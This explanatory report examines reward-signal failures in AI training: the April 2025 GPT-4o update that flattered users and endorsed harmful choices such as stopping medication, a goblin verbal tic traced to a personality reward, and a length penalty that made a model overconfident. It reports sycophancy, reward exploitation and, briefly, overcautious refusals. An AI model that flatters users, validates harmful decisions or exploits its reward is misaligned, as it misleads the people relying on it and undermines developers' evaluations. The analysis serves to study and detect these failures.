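In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI explained the incident briefly on April 29 in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and in more detail on May 2 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Neither account includes measurements of how sycophantic the model was.

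OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and it reached all users on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Chief executive Sam Altman wrote that day that the last couple of updates had made the model's personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", according to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025). Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

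### How the reward signals combined

OpenAI trains ChatGPT models on several reward signals at once, such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also included fresher data and changes to memory, which lets the chatbot draw on a user's earlier conversations.

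Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that together the changes weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The user ratings probably made this worse, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

Ratings are still useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they record a user's immediate reaction. Someone who asks whether to quit a job may give an enthusiastic answer a thumbs-up long before learning whether the advice was good. In its first account, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

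OpenAI hasn't published the weights of its reward signals, but an invented example shows how two changes that seem safe separately can together favor flattery. Suppose a user shares a weak business plan. Before training, the policy is equally likely to give a candid or a flattering answer. The primary signal scores the candid answer 0.5 points higher, while user ratings score the flattering one 0.8 points higher. One change gives user ratings 30% of the total weight. Another reduces the candid answer's lead on the primary signal to 0.3 points. The last column uses the exp(r/β) rule with β = 0.1.

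| Changes made | Candid answer's lead | Share of flattering answers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 | 1% |
| User ratings added | 0.11 | 25% |
| Primary signal weakened | 0.30 | 5% |
| Both | −0.03 | 57% |

With either change alone, most answers are still candid. With both, most are flattering.

OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Calacci, 2025) later tested several models with two weeks of real conversation history from 38 users. Memory profiles were associated with the largest increases in overly affirmative answers, including a 45% rise for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A developer who tests only fresh conversations could therefore underestimate how sycophantic a model will be for regular users.

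### Praise and harmful validation

Effusive praise, the most obvious symptom, looks like a matter of tone, but OpenAI wrote that the model also validated doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Live Science describes a screenshot in which ChatGPT appeared to say it was "proud" of a user for deciding to stop taking medication. In another case, it appeared to reassure someone who reported saving a toaster instead of three cows and two cats. Users shared these examples because they were striking, so they don't show how often the model behaved this way.

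The medication reply was both praise and harmful validation. The same enthusiasm would have been harmless if the user had shared a poem. In the boiling-point example, a preference for long answers did little damage until length conflicted with correctness. If praise works the same way, a model can become dangerous without learning anything new, as soon as a user proposes something dangerous. A developer who noticed more praise on everyday prompts would have good reason to test risky prompts immediately.

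### What the checks found before launch

OpenAI had run several checks on the update, and only the expert testers raised concerns.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Math, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| A/B test with a small group of users | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users seemed to like the update |
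| Expert testers | How the model felt in conversation | Some worried about its tone and style, and some said it "felt" slightly off |
| Sycophancy evaluation | – | None in the launch process |

The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes questions on topics such as suicide and health. OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because of a few subjective remarks. The company released the update and later called this "the wrong call".

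Accounts differ on what the testers had noticed. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable* summarizes a New York Times investigation, which reported that the team responsible for the model's tone found the update too sycophantic and advised against releasing it, but that management went ahead because users in the A/B test came back more often. If OpenAI's version is right, a vague impression of style was an early sign of a failure that nobody had yet identified. If the Times is right, the testers had already identified the failure, and their warning is weak evidence about the value of harmless artifacts.

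The favorable A/B test metrics were weaker evidence than they seemed because OpenAI had trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings and then used the same kind of rating to judge it. A model trained this way should receive better ratings whether or not its advice improves.

Users can also prefer answers that are bad for them. Cheng (2025) ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Sycophantic answers left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet participants rated those answers higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

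The preference for sycophancy may have limits. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants used either an ordinary chatbot, which was already sycophantic, or one prompted to be much more so. They rated the more sycophantic one slightly less useful and less enjoyable. This result is compatible with a preference for sycophancy if people like some validation but don't want ever more of it. An A/B test could then catch an extreme case and still approve a model that is sycophantic enough to do harm.

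We can't tell how many good updates OpenAI would have delayed if it had always held back a release when its testers had doubts. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and it has not said how often testers had similar doubts about the others.

### Whether the change in tone came first

Complaints about tone began before the April update. eWeek's *ChatGPT’s Flattery Problem* traces them to an update on March 27, after which Reddit users described ChatGPT as relentlessly cheerful. Creative Collaboration's *Annoyed ChatGPT users complain about bot’s relentlessly positive tone* (2025) appeared on April 21, three days before the release of the April update began. Judging by these dates alone, the annoying tone looks like an early warning.

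But signs of a more serious problem appeared at least as early. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), The Star's reprint of the Times investigation, reports that Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails in March from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. The users eWeek describes complained about ChatGPT's tone, but they also objected that it would not push back on even their worst ideas.

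The March tone was most likely a milder form of the same failure. This fits OpenAI's explanation, because a reward that favors pleasing the user would encourage both compliments and agreement with harmful beliefs. A shared cause of this kind is little evidence that training exploits harmless features first and serious ones later.

The incident can't show whether praise increased before harmful validation did during training, because OpenAI has not published rates of either for successive checkpoints. A warning can still be useful if both appear at the same point in training. The testers raised their concerns before the April version reached most users, early enough for OpenAI to have stopped the launch.

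### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would treat hallucination, deception, and problems with reliability or personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on proxy measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests look good. Under this policy, testers' remarks about tone could have stopped the April update. OpenAI did not say how strong or widespread such concerns must be to block a launch.

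OpenAI also began adding sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and promised to give interactive testing more weight. It planned an "alpha" phase in which volunteers could try some models before release, and said it would announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It also said it would give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction when training on feedback.

### Praise and agreement as cheap signals

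Later research suggests that counting compliments is a poor way to measure how sycophancy affects people. Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 participants a selection of 30 decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot based on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it.

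Even so, talking to the chatbot moved people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82% had predicted it would push them apart. The chatbot apparently gave people enough useful information to outweigh its bias. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the effect nearly disappeared.

Of the three measures tested, flattery predicted these differences least well and the share of supporting arguments predicted them best. That share is also fairly easy to measure. The researchers sent a model 60 standard messages, two with opposite leanings for each decision, and had another language model count the arguments in its first responses. When the share of supporting arguments was ten percentage points higher, participants' choices converged by about 0.07 standard deviations less. A developer could run the same test on every checkpoint. But the experiment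 measured average effects on mostly economic decisions, so it provides little evidence about effects on someone in a mental health crisis.

A model can also be sycophantic without praising the user. The University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* describes an experiment in which people noticed excessive compliments but often didn't notice when a chatbot adjusted its opinions to theirs in a neutral tone. Many thought the chatbot was more authentic when it did this.

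*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Rajtmajer, 2026) measured a less obvious form of sycophancy in seven models. Each model judged the same Reddit post twice, once as a story about someone else and once as the user's own. The models softened or withheld criticism when the story was presented as the user's own, especially if the user seemed lonely or distressed. They often did this by becoming noncommittal, which a count of compliments would miss. Comparing the two answers is a better test, and it doesn't require deciding which judgment is correct.

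Willison's *7 posts tagged “sycophancy”* quotes results from a classifier that Anthropic used to measure sycophancy in conversations where people sought personal guidance from Claude. The classifier checked whether Claude pushed back, kept its position when challenged, spoke frankly and praised ideas in proportion to their merit. It found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

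### Sycophancy in late 2026

Some forms of sycophancy have declined since the GPT-4o incident, but at least one has grown. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. It counted a finding as expired if the trend across models put the effect at a fifth of its original size or less by the end of September 2026. Of the 50 findings, 22 had expired, 17 had weakened, eight had persisted and three had become stronger.

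Six of the 11 findings about sycophancy and deception no longer held, including the tendency to abandon correct answers when challenged. But models had become more likely to adjust their praise to a user's stated preference. Across these models, then, using the increase in tailored praise to predict more caving under pressure would have given the wrong answer. The two could still rise together within a single training run, but comparing finished models can't show whether they do.

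Conlon and Schwardmann found less change. They sent their 60 messages to 102 other models, including those behind the leading chat products of September 2026. Every model gave more supporting than opposing arguments on average, with no significant trend after 2024. Flattery showed no significant trend either. These results don't necessarily conflict with Queen and Zou's, because Conlon and Schwardmann measured overall flattery, while Queen and Zou's finding concerns praise that changes with the user's preferences.

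*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots, found that ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic than ChatGPT-4o in the chat interface, though substantial problems remained. Tests through the API, which software developers use, gave very different results, so API tests may not reflect what ordinary users experience.

Short tests can make a model look more resistant to pressure than it is. Huang (2026), in *Measuring LLM Sycophancy under Sustained Multi-Turn Pressure*, had a language model play a persistent but mistaken user for up to 25 turns. All seven models tested gave in more often as conversations grew longer, and emotional appeals were the tactic most associated with giving in. This may be why the tendency looks nearly solved in some tests but not in others. Where Huang could read a model's reasoning, it often still contained the correct position even when the answer agreed with the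 user. Comparing the reasoning with the answer could therefore reveal some sycophancy that contains no praise.

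## Goblins and other creature words in OpenAI's GPT-5 models

In November 2025, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The word mostly appeared in metaphors, and a single use did no harm. OpenAI eventually traced the increase to a reward it had used to train one of ChatGPT's optional personalities (*Where the goblins came from*, 2026). OpenAI had measured this change, whereas before the flattering GPT-4o update some testers had only a vague sense that the model's tone was off.

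### From a word count to a reward

After users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include both words. Use of both had risen, with "gremlin" up 52%. Neither increase looked especially alarming, and OpenAI describes no further analysis until GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026 and mentioned the creatures even more. By then some users were complaining that "goblin" appeared in "almost every conversation", according to Gizmodo.

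OpenAI then found that the mentions were concentrated among users who had selected a personality called Nerdy. Its system prompt told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions.

OpenAI then looked for a cause in training. With help from Codex, its coding agent, the company compared responses to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it scored the responses with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited.

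OpenAI retired the personality in mid-March. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. Employees who tested that model in Codex immediately noticed that it mentioned goblins. OpenAI added an instruction, which The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes, telling the model to avoid goblins, raccoons, pigeons and other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* shows that people were discussing the instruction online by April 28. OpenAI published its explanation the next day.

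### How concentrated the goblins were

The two shares reveal how much more often Nerdy responses mentioned goblins, even though OpenAI published no absolute rates. Here is an invented sample of a million responses with 300 goblin mentions, divided in the proportions OpenAI reported:

| | Responses | Goblin mentions | Mentions per 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | 25,000 | 200 | 80 |
| All others | 975,000 | 100 | 1.03 |
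| Total | 1,000,000 | 300 | 3 |

Nerdy responses mentioned goblins at about 78 times the rate of all others (80 versus 1.03 per 10,000). The overall average of 3 per 10,000 describes neither group well, so a developer who tracked only the average would have missed the difference between them, which was the most useful clue.

Retiring the Nerdy personality should have removed about two-thirds of the uses of "goblin", assuming its former users then saw the word as often as other users did. The remaining third came from responses without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI attributes a drop in GPT-5.4 Thinking's creature words to the retirement.

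### The audit as a method

OpenAI's investigation amounts to a procedure that another developer could follow:

1. Count a word in the responses of successive models.
2. Split the count by condition, such as personality, product or type of request.
3. Among training responses to the same task, compare the scores that each reward signal gives to those with and without the word.
4. Measure the word's rate throughout training, both where the suspect reward applies and where it does not.

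Splitting the count shows where to look, but it can't establish that a reward is responsible, because a model told to be playful would probably mention more goblins anyway. Comparing scores within a task is stronger evidence than comparing them across tasks, where a request for a fantasy story might produce both goblins and high scores even if the reward doesn't favor goblins.

If creature words had no effect on the reward, it would favor them in about half the datasets. OpenAI does not give the number of datasets, but a figure of 76.2% requires at least 21. Even with 21, the reward would favor creature words in 16 or more datasets by chance only about 1.3% of the time, if the datasets were independent.

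The comparison leaves some doubt about what the reward favored. Responses with goblins may have been more playful in other ways, and OpenAI had designed the reward to encourage playfulness. Researchers could isolate the effect of the word by replacing each goblin with a plainer metaphor and scoring both versions, as Zhang and colleagues did with formatting.

The preference could have been small. With β = 0.1, a reward that gave a response with the word a 52.5% chance of being preferred over one without it would make a rare word 2.7 times as common. That is a rise of 172%, close to the rise after GPT-5.1. OpenAI has not published the strength of the preference or the β it used.

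### Finding the words to count

OpenAI counted goblins only because an employee had noticed them. Juzek and Ward automated the noticing by comparing a model's output before and after tuning. They had Llama 3.2-3B Base and its tuned version, Instruct, continue the first halves of 9,853 scientific abstracts from 2020, which produced more than two million words per model. They then tested every word for a significant difference in frequency between the two models.

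"Nuanced" rose the most, from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million words. Of the 814 words that Instruct used significantly more than Base, 813 were also more common in its text than in the real second halves of the abstracts. The procedure also flagged "radar", which rose 27-fold. A few of the abstracts were about radar, and Instruct stayed on the topic while Base did not. Someone therefore has to check how the model uses each flagged word. OpenAI had the same problem when it searched for other creature words, since most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

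Detecting a change in how often a rare word appears also requires a large sample. Suppose "goblin" appears in one response per 10,000 and then rises by 175%. In a test set of 1,000 responses, a developer would most likely see no goblins either before or after. In 100,000 responses, the expected counts are 10 and about 28, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* describes an outsider's test in which about an hour of prompting GPT models produced no goblins in basic single-turn chats, possibly because the sample was too small. A company with millions of conversations can detect changes that would not show up in an ordinary benchmark.

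### How the habit spread

The Nerdy reward applied only to responses with the Nerdy prompt, but OpenAI found that creature words rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without that prompt. If both rates in the table above doubled, Nerdy responses would go from 80 mentions per 10,000 to 160, and other responses from about one to two. Nerdy responses would still account for two-thirds of all mentions, so a developer who monitored only that share would miss the spread to other responses.

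This kind of transfer is plausible because the same network produces both kinds of response, so an update that makes a goblin metaphor more likely under one prompt can make it more likely under others. But another part of training could have raised both rates. Training a comparison model without the Nerdy reward would distinguish between these explanations, but OpenAI does not report doing so and says only that the evidence "suggests" transfer.

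Beneficial traits can spread in a similar way. In a separate experiment, OpenAI added a small amount of data rewarding such traits to a model's reinforcement learning. The model improved on tests of deception, reward hacking and harmful advice in domains it had not trained on, even when the trait data came from a single domain.

The word "goblin" could also spread to later models through supervised fine-tuning, because OpenAI reuses some responses from reinforcement learning as sample answers. If a reward makes a word more common in those responses, a model trained to imitate them starts out using the word more often, and further training can increase its use again.

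This loop can outlast the reward. Suppose "goblin" appears once in every 100,000 human-written answers, and reinforcement learning with the faulty reward triples the rate at which a model initially uses the word. The first model starts by imitating only human answers. Each later model starts by imitating a mix of answers, three-quarters from the previous model and the rest from people.

| Model | Goblins per 100,000 sample answers | Goblins per 100,000 responses after reinforcement learning |
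|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 3 |
| Second | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Third, without the faulty reward | 5.9 | 5.9 |

The third model never receives the reward, but it uses the word nearly twice as often as the first model did.

GPT-5.5 appears to have inherited the habit through sample answers in its fine-tuning data, where OpenAI found many examples of "goblin" and "gremlin", along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Although the model launched without a Nerdy personality, it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI does not say whether GPT-5.5 was also trained with the Nerdy reward, so the sample answers may be only part of the explanation.

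### Creatures before GPT-5.1

OpenAI acknowledges that the habit "may have started earlier" than GPT-5.1, and some online commenters date the first goblin mentions to April 2025. If they are right, the Nerdy reward may have amplified an existing habit rather than created it. Either way, the policy must already have produced these words occasionally, because reinforcement learning can only reward words that the policy produces.

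*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quotes one guess about where the goblins first came from: the models trained heavily on coding problems and picked up engineers' habit of calling mysterious bugs "cursed". This could account for a few early goblins, but it does not explain why two-thirds of goblin mentions later appeared under one personality. The evidence that the Nerdy reward amplified the habit is much stronger than the evidence that it started it.

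The 175% figure compares GPT-5.1 with whatever came before it, so if earlier models already overused the word, the total increase over ordinary writing was larger than 175%.

### Whether preference tuning causes other overused words

Researchers outside the companies can't inspect the rewards behind commercial models, so the causes of other verbal habits are harder to establish. For "delve" and similar words, Juzek and Ward scored how predictable human-written and ChatGPT-written abstracts were to two versions of Llama 2, with lower scores meaning more predictable text.

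| Abstracts written by | Llama 2 Base | Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.616 | 1.051 |
| ChatGPT | 1.633 | 0.886 |

The base model predicted the two kinds of abstract about equally well, but the tuned model predicted ChatGPT's clearly better, so something in tuning moved Llama toward ChatGPT's style. The test can't separate the effect of preference tuning from that of supervised fine-tuning, which Llama 2 Chat had also gone through, or the effect of individual words from that of the rest of the style.

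People's preferences have also become difficult to measure. In Juzek and Ward's later experiment, people slightly preferred abstracts with more of the overused words. But they chose the version with more of these words only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", the word whose use had risen the most, compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. They may have come to associate "nuanced" with AI. If so, ratings collected now can't reliably show what annotators liked when the early chatbots were trained.

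The same question arises for contrasts such as "X rather than Y". Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, found that "rather than" was seven times as common in language-processing papers from 2026 as in 2019. They also found signs that preference tuning would encourage the phrase. In three of four public preference datasets, responses containing it were more likely to be preferred, after adjusting for length. Four reward models scored sentences higher with a "rather than" clause than with a different clause of the same length.

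But the phrase "rather than" did not become consistently more common as one open model, Tülu 3 8B, went through training. At each stage, the model wrote papers based on the titles and abstracts of real ones. The table shows how often it used the phrase per 1,000 words.

| Source of titles and abstracts | Original papers | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
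| 2019 papers | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 2026 papers | 1.11 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.21 |

In Tülu 3's preference data, the phrase raised the odds of winning by 9%. Under the exp(r/β) rule with β = 0.1, that would make the phrase 2.4 times as common, but its rate halved on the 2026 papers. With only about 20 to 25 uses per stage, the counts are too small to rule out a modest increase, but they are enough to show that a preference in the data doesn't automatically become a habit.

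*Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026), a study of Mandarin, suggests the opposite. It examined *bushi X, ershi Y* ("not X, but Y"), which five commercial models used 2.5 to 9.2 times as often as people did. In five families of open models, the construction became more common after supervised fine-tuning. It became still more common after DPO in the two families with DPO checkpoints, one of which was Tülu 3. In both families' preference data, winning responses contained it more often than losing ones.

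But these increases were too small to explain the commercial models' habit. Ten of the 12 open checkpoints used the construction fewer than 0.5 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.94 for people and at least 2.38 for the commercial models. Peng and colleagues describe their evidence as observational because they did not retrain any model with the construction removed from its preference data. Commercial developers may use stronger rewards for particular styles or reuse more model-written text, but neither study could test this.

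Some of these habits may be side effects of worthwhile goals. Zamaraeva and colleagues analyzed 256,000 responses from older models that had each received a randomly chosen principle, such as honesty or helpfulness. An instruction to be honest raised the odds of using "rather than" by 15% compared with an instruction to be helpful. The random assignment is good evidence that the instruction caused the change. A monitor that flagged the phrase as a sign of exploitation could therefore raise a false alarm when a developer was only trying to make a model more honest.

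### What the goblin count was worth as a warning

Counting mentions of goblins led OpenAI to a fault in a reward. It also showed that a habit rewarded under one prompt was spreading to others, which testing the reward alone would have missed. A rare word is well suited to this kind of tracing because few parts of training should affect how often a model mentions goblins, whereas many affect the length of its answers. A developer who sees a harmless word spread this way has good reason to check whether more serious habits are spreading too.

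There is much less evidence that the count of creature words was an early warning of damage. OpenAI reported no serious failure from the Nerdy reward and published no comparison of accuracy or honesty with and without that reward. Without a measured fall in quality, the warning's lead time can't be calculated. On the public evidence, an alarm would have been justified by the faulty reward, but it would have been a false alarm if taken to predict a consequential failure.

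*the goblins are the paperclips*, an essay from May 2026, calls the episode the cleanest evidence for the mechanics behind philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a system that pursues paperclips regardless of the harm it causes. The episode does show optimization reinforcing something its designers never intended. But a tic that some users found charming is weak evidence about how far a model would go when the unintended behavior was harmful.

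OpenAI was also slow to find the cause, which took about four months from the first count, and GPT-5.5's training began before then. The November count was early enough to prompt a closer look, but OpenAI had no rule for when an odd word should trigger one. Splitting the mentions by personality would have taken little work and might have exposed the problem then, though OpenAI doesn't say whether the mentions were already concentrated in Nerdy responses.

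Now that OpenAI filters creature words from its training data, a low goblin count in a later model is weak evidence that its rewards are sound, because the model could overuse another phrase instead. Zamaraeva and colleagues found that when GPT-6-sol revised the papers it had written from 2026 abstracts, "rather than" fell from 2.24 to 1.89 uses per 1,000 words, while "X, not Y" rose from 1.42 to 1.94. The model rarely swapped one for the other within a sentence, so the changes may be unrelated. Still, a developer who counted only "rather than" would have concluded that the model was using fewer contrasts. Comparing the frequencies of all words and common phrases before and after training would be more likely to catch a new habit than checking a list of known ones.

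## A length penalty that made a model overconfident

Suppressing a stylistic habit can hide a fault in the reward and also make the model worse in other ways. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues penalized a model for writing long answers. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but it also got more trivia questions wrong and stated more confidence in its answers. The researchers call this bias substitution, where a correction stops the policy from exploiting one spurious feature and the policy learns to exploit a correlated one instead.

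### The experiment

The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, which samples several answers to each prompt and makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. The scores came from Skywork-V2-8B, the reward model that gave bonuses for triple spaces and false details. The researchers then subtracted points for length:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ · (tokens in y) / 100

They set λ to 0 (no penalty), 4 or 8, with four runs of 600 steps at each setting. At λ = 8, 50 extra tokens lowered an answer's score by four points, so the longer answer only tied with the shorter one if its original score implied a 98% chance of beating it.

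After training, each model answered 1,000 factual questions from TriviaQA in its own words and gave the probability that each answer was correct. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked the answers. The researchers also tested the models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, and on a sycophancy test that measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user challenges it.

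AUROC measures how well a model's stated confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. It is the probability that the model was more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Suppose a model gave 90% and 70% to two correct answers, and 80% and 60% to two wrong ones. The correct answer has the higher confidence in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, the AUROC would be 0.5.

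| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Correct answers abandoned | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

At λ = 8, the changes in length, TriviaQA accuracy, confidence and AUROC were statistically significant, but the changes in MMLU accuracy and sycophancy were not. Training without the penalty left accuracy and confidence about where they started, so the penalty caused the damage. The size of the damage is less certain, because the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 0.29 to 0.52.

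The length penalty made the model more overconfident, mostly by lowering its accuracy. Without the penalty, the model's mean confidence exceeded its accuracy by 24 percentage points. At λ = 8, the gap was 43 points. Accuracy had fallen by 15 points, and mean confidence had risen by 4 when it should have fallen too.

Without the penalty, answers grew by only 12 tokens, perhaps because training capped them at 256 tokens, so there was little excess length to correct. The milder penalty brought answers back to about their original length, and its effects on accuracy and confidence were too small to distinguish from chance. The clear harm came at λ = 8, which pushed answers well below their original length.

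### Where the pressure went

The researchers attribute the overconfidence to the length penalty, which discouraged hedging. The words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" take up about nine tokens, which adds a penalty of 0.72 points at λ = 8. Models also tend to write more when they are uncertain, because they add qualifications and alternatives. A length penalty therefore falls most heavily on the answers where caution is most useful.

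*One Bias After Another* showed that the reward model already penalized hedging. Similarly, *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that reward models used for PPO gave higher scores to answers that stated high confidence, regardless of their quality. Dropping a hedge could therefore both avoid the length penalty and raise the original score.

This explanation is plausible but untested. The researchers did not measure whether the reward model's preference for confidence had more influence on the penalized policies. They suggest comparing answers to the same prompt to see how strongly confidence predicts reward after adjusting for length.

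The explanation also accounts for the rise in confidence better than for the much larger fall in accuracy. Pressure to be brief might have lowered accuracy directly. More refusals could also have lowered it, since the grader would presumably have marked them wrong. The researchers did not count refusals, but they consider an increase unlikely, and the rise in stated confidence is some evidence against one.

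Other research has found similar shifts. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* applied the same kind of length penalty to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using PPO and a different reward model. Win rates still declined late in training, and the remaining problem was overcautious refusals. Similarly, when researchers stop an image classifier from relying on a known shortcut, it can rely more on another.

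A length penalty could also encourage sycophancy, although it did not do so measurably here. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts in which the community had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the post. This is only a correlation, and it held in six of the eight models. But if agreeing takes fewer words than explaining what someone did wrong, penalizing length rewards a policy for agreeing.

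Length and sycophancy can also rise together. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), whose work the paper cites, found that a policy trained to exploit a reward model's bias toward verbosity also became more sycophantic, and vice versa. A monitor therefore can't assume that sycophantic models write either longer or shorter answers.

Length penalties do not always cause serious harm. *side effects of length penalty in rl*, a write-up of a two-week research sprint, describes training Qwen3-4B and Nemotron-Nano-8B on math with a penalty on the length of their reasoning. The models became more faithful in a test that plants hints in questions. They showed some laziness and took some shortcuts, but the write-up describes none of these examples as very concerning. One difference is that math answers can be marked right or wrong, which leaves less room for a confident tone to earn reward.

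### Why a fixed test set can't reveal the problem

A correction for one spurious feature can have six outcomes, depending on what happens to true quality and to the other spurious features:

| True quality | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

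Developers often evaluate a correction by running the corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, for example to check that its scores no longer depend on length and that it still picks the better answer. The researchers proved that no score computed this way can reliably distinguish success from contaminated success, overcorrection or substitution, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer in the set.

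The proof constructs four situations with identical test results but different outcomes. In a version adapted to this experiment, each answer has standardized scores for length, confidence and quality. The reward model adds the three scores, and the correction removes length from the sum. All four situations use the same reward model, correction and test set, and differ only in how length correlates with confidence and quality in the starting policy's answers.

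If the features follow a normal distribution and β = 1, then under the exp(r/β) rule, rewarding length raises the average of every other feature by that feature's correlation with length. Removing the reward reverses these shifts.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in length | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
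| 0 | −0.5 | −1 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.25 | −1 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Length falls by the same amount in all four cases, so a developer who watched only length would see four successes. The test set can't help, because it doesn't show which features occur together in the starting policy's answers.

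The theorem shows that fixed tests can fail, but they can still be useful. The paper cites an experiment by Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), who trained policies against ten reward models of varying accuracy. Test accuracy predicted the quality of the resulting policies fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.75 under best-of-n and 0.61 under PPO.

Rankings also don't show changes in the scale of the scores. If a correction halves every score, the reward model ranks answers in the same order, but the policy behaves as if the KL penalty had doubled. The researchers therefore recommend reporting how widely scores vary before and after a correction.

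### What measuring the policies can reveal

A second theorem shows that measuring the trained policies is enough to identify the outcome. A developer optimizes one policy with the correction and another without it, then compares their true quality and their other spurious features. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since these are the quantities that define the outcomes. The practical difficulty is choosing what to measure. In the length experiment, the conclusion at λ = 8 depends on that choice:

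| What the developer measures besides length | Apparent outcome |
|---|---|
| MMLU | No effect |
| MMLU and confidence | Neutral substitution |
| TriviaQA | Overcorrection |
| TriviaQA and confidence | Harmful substitution |

The researchers recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and testing each correction on two or more starting policies from different model families. Best-of-n or a short reinforcement learning run is enough for these tests. Even a good result shows only that none of the measured features changed. The classification also does not establish what caused the harm, because a result counts as harmful substitution whenever quality falls and another spurious feature changes, even if the two are unrelated.

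### A correction that passed its test

The researchers also retested the correction from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), which estimates how a reward model's scores depend on length and subtracts that effect. A small Llama model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and the researchers selected the answer that each of five reward models scored highest, with and without the correction.

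Across the pooled answers to all AlpacaEval prompts, the calibration reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037, almost eliminating the bias by this measure. But best-of-n compares only answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the average strength rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. Four of the five reward models ended up preferring shorter answers. The within-prompt average also rose on GSM8K math problems, but all five models preferred longer answers.

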